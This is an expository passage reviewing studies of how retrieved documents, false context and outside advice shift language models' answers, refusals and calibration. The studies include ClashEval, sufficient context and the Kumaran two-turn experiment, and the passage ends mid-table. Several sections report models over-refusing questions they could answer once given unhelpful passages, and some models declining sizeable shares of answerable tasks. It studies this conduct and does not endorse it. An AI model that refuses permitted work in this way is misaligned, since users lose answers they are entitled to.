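Adding irrelevant documents to the explanation lowered Qwen's accuracy, and its confidence appropriately fell by about as much. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that unrelated documents rarely raise confidence and that some models can distinguish documents that are relevant to the answer from those that aren't.

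The last row shows the results with only irrelevant documents. Qwen's accuracy was 15 points lower than with no documents, but its confidence was about the same. Phi-3.5, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, became less accurate and far more confident. Some of the other results probably reflect trouble with the prompt. For example, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 59% to 21% even when the explanation was included.

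### When the documents don't contain the answer

If a model answers wrongly from search results, either the documents lacked the answer or the model misused them. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated the two cases in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite and plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

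Documents can be sufficient to answer a question even if the answer they give is false. A page that gives a false closing date for the Olympics is sufficient, but two pages that give different dates are not if there is no way to decide between them. A person or model can therefore judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge it, and the model's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. Labels based on whether the documents contained the known right answer matched on 81%.

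They then tested models of 2024 on three sets of questions, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Documents made the models readier to answer:

| Model | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 19% |

A model that declines every question is probably reacting to the prompt more than to gaps in its knowledge, so Gemini's drop in refusals may exaggerate the effect of the documents. But the extra answers that models gave with documents were often wrong. When the documents were insufficient, all the models often gave wrong answers when they should have declined, Gemma 2 27B most of all. Even with sufficient documents, wrong answers were usually more common than refusals.

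When the documents were insufficient, the three larger models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, depending on the model and the question set, so declining all such questions would be too strict. Sometimes the models could answer without the documents or supply a missing step, and sometimes they guessed a yes-or-no question correctly.

Joren and colleagues combined the model's own confidence with a label for whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question, and had the system decline to answer when the combined score was low. At the strictest settings, this raised Gemma's accuracy on the HotpotQA questions it answered by more than 10 points over using confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5 points when it answered about 70% of the questions. These gains suggest that the models' confidence did not fully account for what the documents lacked.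 The label added nothing on Musique, a harder set on which Gemma was right only 18% of the time.

A model can also learn to judge whether it has enough evidence to answer. In Li and colleagues' test of the newborn with a bowel obstruction, confidence changed little as evidence accumulated. They trained four models so that their confidence before answering matched how often they succeeded with the evidence they had. This cut the Brier score by up to 60% and raised the AUROC by up to 0.16 on clinical diagnosis and on questions that require several facts. After training, the models' confidence depended on which evidence was present as well as how much.

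### Refusing questions the model could answer

Unhelpful documents can also make a model decline to answer too often. Zhou and colleagues first asked models each question repeatedly without documents to find out which ones they could answer. Then they added ten passages. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where "known" questions are those that the model could usually answer without documents.

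| Documents | Known questions refused | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41% |
| Ten unhelpful | 36% | 17% |
| One supporting and nine unhelpful | 0% | 86% |

A model that knows when the Olympics ended, for example, may answer "I don't know" after reading about the monobob, an Olympic bobsled event. One supporting passage among the ten was enough to stop the refusals, and adding ten more unhelpful passages hardly changed calibration. The presence of the answer therefore mattered much more than the number of unhelpful passages.

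Training a model to admit ignorance can make this worse. R-tuning teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong before the training. After R-tuning, Qwen refused to answer 68% of the questions it knew when all ten passages were unhelpful. This figure fell to 27% when the training prompts included unhelpful passages and the target was refusal only for questions the model didn't know. Models trained only with supporting passages never refused in this test, and they were better calibrated than the original model. However, fewer refusals didn't always come with better calibration.

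Zhou and colleagues also tested a method that chooses between the model's own knowledge and the documents. They measured how uncertain the model was without documents and how much the documents changed that uncertainty. If the model seemed to know the answer already, the system used the model's own knowledge. Otherwise, it could refuse to answer. With the original Qwen model and ten unhelpful passages, this method refused to answer 28% of known questions, compared with 77% for a single cut-off on uncertainty.

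Commercial models from 2025 differ widely in how often they refuse to answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) counted refusals on English and Japanese tasks where the documents contained enough information to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 26% of them, GPT-5 6.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.6%. Claude's caution helped when documents contradicted each other, because it identified the conflict and declined in every such task. Many other models relied on one source without checking it against the rest. When evidence was missing, many models made up plausible answers.

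### Why the findings differ

A model can refuse too many questions and still be overconfident in the answers it gives. When Qwen received ten unhelpful passages, it declined about a third of the questions, and most of its remaining answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that the model was far too confident in these remaining answers. A test has to measure both refusals and answers to detect both problems.

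The prompt affects which failure shows up. Liu and colleagues asked for a final answer and a percentage, and their standard prompts didn't mention the option of declining. An uncertain model can then express its uncertainty only in the percentage. When declining is an accepted response, some of that uncertainty leads to refusals instead. Zhou and colleagues left refused questions out of their main comparison of confidence measures, so the documents could change which questions counted towards the score.

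The two papers also use "irrelevant" differently. Zhou and colleagues used a search engine to find unhelpful passages that closely resembled the question. Liu and colleagues would class many of these, including the monobob passage, as on topic but insufficient. Such a passage might signal to a model that the answer should be there but is missing, whereas a paragraph about bread is easy to ignore. Liu and colleagues also kept the good passage in the tests where confidence rose, while Zhou and colleagues saw refusals when they removed it.

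The choice of confidence measure can reverse a result. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B ten unhelpful passages with English questions. The Brier score worsened from 0.127 to 0.192 when they measured confidence by agreement among 16 sampled answers, but improved from 0.445 to 0.139 when they used a percentage the model stated with its answer. Liu and colleagues used stated percentages and Ozaki and colleagues used option probabilities, so their disagreement about irrelevant passages may not be due to the models.

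Across the studies, models mostly use a supporting document when one is present, and adding irrelevant documents does limited harm. When none of the supplied documents supports the answer, accuracy can fall below what it is with no documents, but models' confidence in the answers they still give tends not to fall with it.

### Measures that break the rules for uncertainty

Soudani and colleagues tested seven measures of uncertainty against their five rules for how a document should change a model's uncertainty. Three of the rules cover cases where the answer stays the same, and these rest on intuition. The other two cover cases where the answer changes, and they follow from the premise that a right answer should have lower uncertainty than a wrong one. Suppose the model first says that Manchester United plays at Wembley, then reads a true document and switches to Old Trafford. The document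 contradicts the first answer and supports the second, so the first must be wrong and the second right, and uncertainty has to fall. If the model instead switches from Old Trafford to Wembley, uncertainty has to rise.

The table shows how two of the measures changed for Llama2-chat 7B on PopQA. Predictive entropy is the average negative log probability of ten sampled answers, and this version of semantic entropy also uses the answers' probabilities. BM25 retrieved the documents, except in the last row.

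| Answer and document | Uncertainty should | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged and supported | Fall | 0.74 → 0.42 | 3.78 → 3.21 |
| Unchanged and contradicted | Rise | 1.07 → 0.75 | 4.16 → 3.55 |
| Changed to the supported answer | Fall | 1.38 → 0.35 | 4.89 → 3.02 |
| Changed to a contradicted answer | Rise | 0.93 → 0.64 | 4.15 → 3.55 |
| Unchanged, irrelevant document | Stay about the same | 0.90 → 0.91 | 3.90 → 4.32 |

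Two of the seven measures are versions of two others that give more weight to meaningful words, and the remaining three are scores based on how similar the ten answers are to one another. All seven fell in each of the first four rows, so they satisfied the two rules that require a fall and broke the two that require a rise. Results for irrelevant documents were mixed. On some question sets, only the two versions with weighted words passed that test for Llama2-chat. For Mistral-7B, all seven measures passed on PopQA but not on the other two sets.

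Part of the test is rough because it treats any unchanged wrong answer as contradicted, even though a BM25 passage may not mention the subject. But the same problem appeared when Soudani and colleagues used documents they knew contained the right answer. When Llama2-chat read one of these documents and switched from the right answer to a wrong one, its uncertainty fell significantly on five of the seven measures.

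Almost any document seems to make a model's samples more alike. On PopQA, a score of how much Mistral-7B's ten answers differed fell from 0.48 without documents to 0.05 with an irrelevant one, close to the 0.03 with the right one. With the irrelevant document, Mistral may have given nearly the same refusal every time, which this score would register as near-certainty.

Soudani and colleagues propose a correction that multiplies the uncertainty by a factor based on whether the answer changed and whether the document supports each answer:

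corrected U = (k₄ − k₁E − k₂R₁ − k₃R₂) × U

E measures how similar the answer without the document is to the answer with it, and R₁ and R₂ measure how well the document supports the first and second answer. All three range from 0 to 1. When a separate fact-checking model supplied the support scores, the best weights k₁ to k₄ were 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. These weights multiply the uncertainty by 0.2 if the answer is unchanged and fully supported, and by 1.2 if it changes and has no support.

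The correction gives nearly all its weight to whether the document supports the final answer. With passages retrieved by Contriever, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on PopQA from 0.64 to 0.72. But uncertainty rose, as it should, in only 41% of the cases where the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The rules also assume that documents are true and don't contradict each other. If a document is false and the model switches to the wrong answer in it, the correction can cut the uncertainty of that answer by about 70%.

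### Three rules for unreliable documents

Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that documents are reliable. They propose three rules for the answer and stated confidence together:

| Rule | When it applies | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict independence | Some passages support a wrong answer | Respond as if there were no passages |
| Noise invariance | Some passages are irrelevant | Respond as if those passages were absent |
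| Parametric fallback | No passage supports the right answer | Respond as if there were no passages |

A model can't look up which passages are false, so it is prompted to check whether the passages that offer an answer disagree, and to ignore them if they do. A false passage that no other passage contradicts would not trigger this rule.

Liu and colleagues then trained the four models to follow the rules:

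1. Take questions from HotpotQA and give each one three passages, which either conflict, support one answer with some noise, or contain no answer.
2. Have the model write 16 responses to each question. Every response judges the passages, applies the rules, and gives an answer and a confidence.
3. Discard responses that misjudge the passages or ignore the rules.
4. For each question, keep the response with the lowest Brier score, which means high confidence if the answer is right and low confidence if it is wrong.
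5. Keep the questions that all four models have in common, balance the three kinds of passage set, and train each model on its own 1,945 remaining responses.

The table shows the average ECE over the four question sets with BM25 passages, along with the results without documents.

| Model | No documents | Documents | Documents, rules in the prompt | Documents, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
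| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Training improved calibration in every model, but the average error was still large, at 0.25 to 0.38. Calibration also improved with real search results, even though Gemini had written the unhelpful passages used in training. For Qwen2.5-7B, putting the rules in the prompt helped calibration almost as much as training. Training on only the answers and confidence scores, without the written judgments of the passages, improved calibration much less in most models and worsened it in the two DeepSeek models. On the synthetic test sets, average accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points in three models and fell by about 5 points in Llama.

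The fourth training step could teach overconfidence on questions that the model only sometimes gets right. If a model answers a question correctly in 8 of 16 attempts, its confidence should be about 50%. But the filter favors right answers given with 100% confidence, because they have a perfect Brier score.

### Falling back on what the model already knows

The conflict rule is the most doubtful of the three. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the question is which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from. One passage correctly names Rigel VII, and two others name Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before training, Llama answered Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. After training, it identified the conflict, disregarded the passages and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. The lower confidence was much more appropriate for a wrong answer, but Llama had discarded the right answer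 and given one that none of the passages contained.

Bayes' rule shows when a model should fall back on its original probability after reading conflicting sources. Suppose the model that gave Rome a probability of 0.73 of being farther north than New York now reads one source that names Rome and another that names New York. If the sources are independent and equally reliable, they cancel out and the probability should stay at 0.73, as it does under the conflict rule. But if the source for New York is right 88% of the time and the source for Rome only 60%, the probability of Rome should fall to 0.36, while the conflict rule would still leave it at 0.73.

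Documents that are newer than the model make the problem worse. For example, if a city has elected a new mayor since the model's training ended, a search might return last week's election report and an old biography of the previous mayor. Because the sources disagree, the model follows the rule and falls back on its parametric knowledge, naming the previous mayor with the same confidence it had before the search. That confidence may be very high, since the answer used to be true. The model could have used the dates on the two pages to work out who is mayor now.

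Liu and colleagues acknowledge that parametric knowledge can be out of date and that one of the conflicting passages may be right. They defend the rule as a cautious choice for calibration and note that accuracy mostly held up. But all four question sets and the Wikipedia snapshot date from 2023 or earlier, while the models came out in 2024 and 2025, so the tests provide little evidence about newer facts. Falling back on parametric knowledge is also cautious only if the model's confidence without documents is low when it should be, and these four models were worst calibrated without documents.

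## Documents that contradict what the model learned in training

A model that always answers from what it learned in training will repeat outdated facts, but if it always relies on the document it is given, it will repeat any errors there. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found in *ClashEval* that GPT-4o answered 9% of questions about recent news correctly without a document and 97% with the right article. It answered 63% of questions about Olympic records correctly without a document, so a page with a false record could replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

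Bayes' rule gives the right balance between the model's answer and a document's if we know how reliable each is. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model favours one, but a source that is right 88% of the time gives the other.

| Confidence before | Confidence in the same answer after | Better answer now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.17 | The source's, at 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.35 | The source's, at 0.65 |
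| 0.95 | 0.72 | The model's, at 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | The model's, at 0.93 |

The model should switch to the document's answer only if the source's reliability is higher than the model's starting confidence in its own answer. Whichever answer it gives, its final confidence should be lower than the higher of those two figures, because the disagreement is a reason for doubt. This assumes that the starting confidence is well calibrated. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) applies a similar idea with a method that keeps both answers, attaches a learned confidence to each fact the model states, and makes trust in the document an explicit prior.

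The right answer also depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks what a report gives as the closing date of the Olympics wants the date in the report, even if it is wrong. A model can have high confidence that the report gives that date and low confidence that the date is true. *Task Matters* (2025) argues that the balance between the context and what the model learned in training should depend on the task, and warns that blindly following the context could be particularly harmful when a model is evaluating other text.

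### How often models of 2024 followed a false document

ClashEval has 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, years, names and places. For each question, Wu and colleagues took a page containing the answer, replaced that answer with false ones ranging from slightly off to absurd, and compared the model's answers with and without the page. The table covers cases in which either the model's own answer or the page was right, but not both.

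| Model | Followed a false document | Followed a true document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Claude Opus followed true documents as often as GPT-4o did but followed false ones half as often, so it rejected more errors without rejecting more correct information.

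Models were less likely to follow a document if its answer was implausible. Without a document, GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg. The correct figure, given in the original document, was 30 mg. When the document gave 45 mg instead, GPT-4o adopted that figure, but when the document gave 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg again.

Models were also less likely to follow a document if they had been confident without it. For every 10 percentage points of extra probability on the model's own answer, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. The effect is in the right direction but small. Even at the steepest rate, a model certain of its answer would follow the document only 45 points less often than one with no confidence.

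Wu and colleagues then compared the model's answers with and without the document and used the one with the higher average probability per token. On questions where at least one source was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 69%. The comparison still favoured the document, because answers given with a document nearly always had high probabilities, while the probabilities of answers given without one were spread almost evenly.

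Comparing percentiles removes this advantage. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.80 without the document, higher than 75% of answers given without a document. Another has a probability of 0.95 with the document, higher than only 40% of answers given with one. The system keeps the first answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75% with this method, but when the document was correct, the system kept a wrong answer about four times as often as before.

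### Newer models and the effect of instructions

Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether models follow documents that contradict what they learned. In a 2021 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, models kept their own answers about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted them. In a later experiment by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, models followed the contradicting text about 96% of the time. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the false text. Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in an existing passage, which can leave the rest of the passage inconsistent with the new name, while the later study used coherent and convincing passages.

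Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. For each question, the model saw one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." In one version the sentence came with the question, and in another it came after the model had answered. In a third version, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer. Arrows run from the results for obscure subjects to those for well-known ones, judged by Wikipedia page views.

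| Model | Sentence with the question | Sentence after the model's answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% → 99% | 95% → 71% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 99% | 95% → 72% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% → 97% | 96% → 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% → 72% | 85% → 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% → 94% | 64% → 43% | 71% |

The rates near 100% overstate how easily a false sentence overrides what the commercial models learned in training. Without the sentence, these models answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases there was no correct answer to override. A lone sentence before a question also looks like text the user wants the model to read. When the instruction ruled out that interpretation, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini mostly stopped following the false sentence, while Llama and DeepSeek still followed it much more often.

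These results show which answer a model gave, but it might have given the false director's name with either high or low confidence. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) looked for one visible sign of doubt by checking whether the model pointed out that the document conflicted with what it had learned in training. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions that all five usually answered correctly without a document.

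When a false document accompanied a multiple-choice question, most answers agreed with the document in every question set except one built from overtly counterfactual claims. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict, and GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek noted it more often in their reasoning than in the explanation meant for the user, so readers who see only the final response would miss some of the warnings.

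In a second experiment, the models did writing tasks based on false documents. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Luo and colleagues point out that users are also least likely to notice an error in a plausible document. The models rated the documents' plausibility themselves, so the ones they rated most plausible may not be the ones that would convince an expert.

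### Wrong answers with low uncertainty

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) measured uncertainty directly. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages to point to plausible wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9B, an Arabic-centred model, answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers.

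The models got many questions right in nearly all 15 attempts when given correct passages, and many wrong in nearly all 15 when given misleading ones. The results were more mixed without passages.

The uncertainty measures treat each logit as an amount of evidence for its token. They use only the K highest logits, a₁ to a_K, which have the sum a₀. Epistemic uncertainty, which is meant to show a lack of evidence, is

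EU = K / Σ (aₖ + 1)

and falls as the logits rise. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that would remain even with plenty of evidence, for instance because a question has several good answers. Its formula is

AU = −Σ (aₖ / a₀) × (ψ(aₖ + 1) − ψ(a₀ + 1))

where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm for large inputs. AU is highest when the logits are equal.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea by asking Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States is. For each of three contexts, they list five logits for the first token. The last two columns show the results of applying the EU formula and the softmax to those five values.

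| Context | Answer | Logits | EU | Probability of first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Joe Biden | 30.6, 25.9, 25.8, 20.4, 4.6 | 0.045 | 0.98 |
| A claim that "Oliver Trump" won in 2024 | Oliver Trump | 45.3, 32.0, 30.4, 28.6, 8.3 | 0.033 | Over 0.99 |
| A request to think about who won in 2024 | I don't know | 23.3, 21.0, 19.8, 19.0, 10.5 | 0.051 | 0.87 |

The false claim produced the lowest epistemic uncertainty (EU) of the three. However, a lower EU does not always mean higher confidence as measured by token probabilities, because EU depends on the overall level of the logits and those probabilities do not. For example, adding 10 to every logit in the first row would lower EU from 0.045 to 0.031 but leave the probability of "Joe" at 0.98.

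For whole responses, Zhou and colleagues averaged the lowest token-level EU scores, usually the ten lowest, and compared two groups of questions:

- **Wrong to right.** The model was mostly wrong without a passage (under 40% of attempts correct) and mostly right with the correct one (over 60%). Uncertainty fell, most clearly in Qwen and Gemma.
- **Right to wrong.** The model was mostly right without a passage and mostly wrong with the misleading one. Uncertainty should have risen, but it stayed low or fell. Gemma's scores were the lowest and most tightly bunched, while Fanar's average moved only a little.

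The uncertainty of a fourth model, gpt-oss-20B, also stayed about the same when misleading passages made it wrong. That is better than becoming more certain, but its uncertainty still did not signal the error.

The prompt makes these results harder to interpret. When passages were provided, the models were instructed to answer only from them and to say they didn't know if the passages lacked the answer. A model that follows these instructions can be rightly sure of what a false passage contains. Its low uncertainty could still mislead a user who takes it as a sign of truth, but the experiment doesn't establish that the models had become surer of the false claim itself. The prompt also asked for a citation, which may have lengthened the answers, and the ten lowest scores tend to be lower in a longer answer because there are more tokens to choose from. Experiments by Liu and colleagues support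 the broader conclusion using a different measure, as contradictory passages also did the most damage to stated confidence.

### A classifier for unreliable answers

Since uncertainty scores missed many of these errors, Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on hidden states. They used logistic regression, which gives each number in the hidden state a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. They compared classifiers that used the final token, the tokens containing the answer, the single token with the highest or lowest EU, or an average over several tokens chosen by EU or position.

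The table compares two of the classifiers with three existing measures, using AUROCs averaged over Fanar, Qwen and Gemma. LogTokU multiplies the two kinds of uncertainty for each token and averages the result over the ten least reliable tokens. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Measure | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
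| P(True) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| LogTokU | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Classifier, final token | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Classifier, average of selected tokens | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The classifiers were clearly better than the average log probability, which needs no training, on TruthfulQA and maths, but had almost no advantage over it on TriviaQA. Selecting tokens by uncertainty didn't help overall. Both classifiers averaged 0.77 across the nine combinations of model and question set, even though the figures for the selected tokens come from whichever selection worked best.

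The LogTokU score for Gemma on TruthfulQA is uncertain because Zhou and colleagues report 0.790 in the conference paper and 0.489 in the preprint. The table uses the conference paper's score. In that paper, they also say that the best classifiers usually use the middle layers, and that there is no principled way to pick the layer in advance.

The evaluation describes no misleading passages in these three question sets, so it is unclear whether the classifier can detect the errors that motivated it, in which a false document makes the model confidently wrong. A classifier trained on answers given without documents might learn signs of missing knowledge that could be absent when the model copies from a document.

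### Persuasive contexts and susceptible subjects

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure the effect of context on all the possible answers at once. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is

persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

The sum runs over the answers a, and p(a | q) is the answer's average probability over all the contexts in the test. A score of 0 means that the context leaves the probabilities at their average. The susceptibility score of a question about a particular subject, such as a country, is the average persuasion score, weighted by how often each context occurs:

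susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

Suppose a model is given a sentence that names either Ljubljana (correct) or Maribor (incorrect) as the capital of Slovenia, with the two versions equally common, and is then asked for the capital. It then gets the same kind of test for an invented country, about which it learned nothing in training.

| | Slovenia | Invented country |
|---|---|---|
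| Probability of city 1 after a sentence naming it | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Probability of city 1 after a sentence naming city 2 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Average probability of city 1 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Persuasion of the sentence naming city 1 | 0.033 | 0.49 |
| Persuasion of the sentence naming city 2 | 0.018 | 0.49 |
| Susceptibility | 0.026 | 0.49 |

The model is about 19 times as susceptible to context about the invented country. For Slovenia, the true sentence has a higher persuasion score than the false one, because the true sentence cuts the probability of the wrong city from 6% to 1%. The scores measure how much the probabilities shift, but not whether the shift was justified.

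Du and colleagues applied the scores to six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using questions on 122 topics. Contexts that mentioned the subject of the question were almost always more persuasive than those that didn't. Adding "Definitely" to a claim made it more persuasive for yes-or-no questions but not for open-ended ones.

When questions were open-ended, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers about real subjects were significantly less susceptible to context than its answers about invented ones on 73 of the 122 topics. Susceptibility also tended to be lower for facts that appeared more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. Du and colleagues used only the probabilities of the next token, so the scores can miss a shift between two answers that begin with the same token. The results also depend on which contexts the test includes.

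### Repeating a candidate answer

Measuring susceptibility may be a way to detect missing knowledge without a reference answer. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) proposed iterative prompting, which puts a candidate answer into the prompt, repeats it, and measures how much its probability rises.

The reasoning is that repetition alone is poor evidence. If a model knows how the correct answers to a question are distributed, one answer should tell it nothing about the next:

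p(second answer = y | first answer = y) = p(first answer = y)

If a model gives "Maribor" a probability of 0.01 as the capital of Slovenia, and repeating it several times in the prompt raises that only to 0.02, the model has a firm answer that the repetition barely affects. If a candidate answer about an obscure fact goes from 0.10 to 0.80, the model probably learned little about that fact in training. A large rise therefore indicates epistemic uncertainty. The test can also distinguish this uncertainty from the spread of probability across several valid answers. A model asked to name any French city may give Lyon a probability of 0.10, and if it treats many answers as valid, repeating "Lyon" should leave that figure about the same.

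But the test can't detect a wrong answer that training has firmly established. If the model learned the answer from thousands of web pages, repeating an alternative in the prompt may lower that answer's probability no more than if it were correct. The test can also raise false alarms. Language models tend to continue repeated patterns, so a candidate's probability may rise through copying even when the model has learned the correct answer. A model trained to follow instructions might also treat the repeated answer as a hint about what the user wants.

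### Attention heads and neurons behind the contest

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced how a false statement competes with a stored fact inside GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of France was Rome and then asked for the capital. They switched off parts of the network, or blocked attention between particular words, and recorded how the probability of the answer changed.

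The final token, where the network predicts the answer, first received the content of the question. In later layers, some attention heads copied "Rome" from the context while others recalled "Paris" from what the model had learned. Jin and colleagues call these context heads and memory heads. When the prompt also contained a true statement, GPT-2 XL chose the answer it had learned in training 98% of the time, but it copied that answer from the context instead of recalling it.

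Jin and colleagues could shift models' answers toward either memory or the context by removing selected attention heads. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the share of answers that matched memory from 50% to 94%, and removing memory heads raised the share that matched the context from 50% to 89%.

An attention head's role can change with the form of the false context. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared single false sentences with coherent false paragraphs in Gemma-2B. Of the four heads with the strongest effect on the contextual answer after a false sentence, two had the opposite effect after a false paragraph. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes from this that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either its memory or the context.

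Changes to several heads could also work against each other. With false paragraphs, the average probability of the remembered answer was 0.03. Changing the most useful head raised it to 0.12 and changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues got better results by running the model twice. In the first run, they saved the outputs of a few heads that helped in every kind of conflict, and in the second they added scaled copies of those outputs.

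Entropy neurons are more directly connected to confidence. This small group of units mostly changes how spread out the next-token probabilities are and has less effect on which token is most likely. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, switched off 12 of them in Phi-1.5, a model with about a billion parameters, to see whether they suppress copying from the context. When the prompt falsely stated that Kentucky's official language was Japanese, switching them off changed the model's answer from English to Japanese.

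When Tighidet and colleagues switched off these neurons, only 0.4% of the answers that had matched memory changed to match the context, compared with 0.2% when they switched off random neurons. Among answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% changed to match the context, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. These neurons seem to limit copying from the context, but they account for only a small part of how the model chooses between a document and its own knowledge.

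## The model's own earlier answer and advice from others

When a user replies to a chatbot, the context usually still contains the chatbot's earlier answer. That answer isn't new evidence, because the model computed it from the same question. Advice from another source can be evidence, and its weight should depend on how often that source is right. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that models became too confident when they could see their first answer, and lost too much confidence when another source disagreed with it.

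### The two-turn design

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. One asked whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. Each test had two turns:

1. The model chose an option, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each one.
2. A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the model its first answer or put "xx" in its place. It also described another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer replaced by "xx". The model then gave a final answer, and the researchers recorded the probabilities again.

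The second prompt had 36 versions, which combined two ways of treating the first answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy. Gemma received every question in all 36. Hiding the first answer wouldn't work with people, who would remember what they had said, but Gemma had no trace of an answer that wasn't in its context.

Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence in the first answer throughout, even when the final answer was different. They softened the token probabilities with a temperature of 3.3, which they chose using 40,000 other questions. This gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88. All figures are from the 2025 preprint; a later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

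### Keeping a visible answer

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it couldn't see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | About 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | Near 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The figure of about 12% follows from the averages. It is a baseline because changes without any advice come only from random sampling and small differences between the two prompts. Showing Gemma its first answer eliminated these changes.

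Confidence followed the same pattern. Without advice, Gemma's average confidence in its first answer stayed within 0.001 of its starting value when it could not see that answer, but ended up 0.21 too high when it could, although it had received no new information.

Choice-supportive bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to favour an option after choosing it. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models for it in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, but did not measure confidence. One agent chose between two candidates, and a second agent, which was told the choice, described neutral traits of both. Most models described the chosen candidate's traits favourably or neutrally, and all of them described the rejected candidate's traits with a negative slant. Small changes to a prompt, such as adding the words "to you", could greatly alter the bias.

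### Overreacting to disagreement

Kumaran and colleagues calculated how much the advice should have changed each model's confidence, using an ideal observer that applies Bayes' rule to the model's initial confidence and takes the adviser's stated accuracy as true. The table shows how far, on average, each model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal observer's.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
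|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| None | Shown | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
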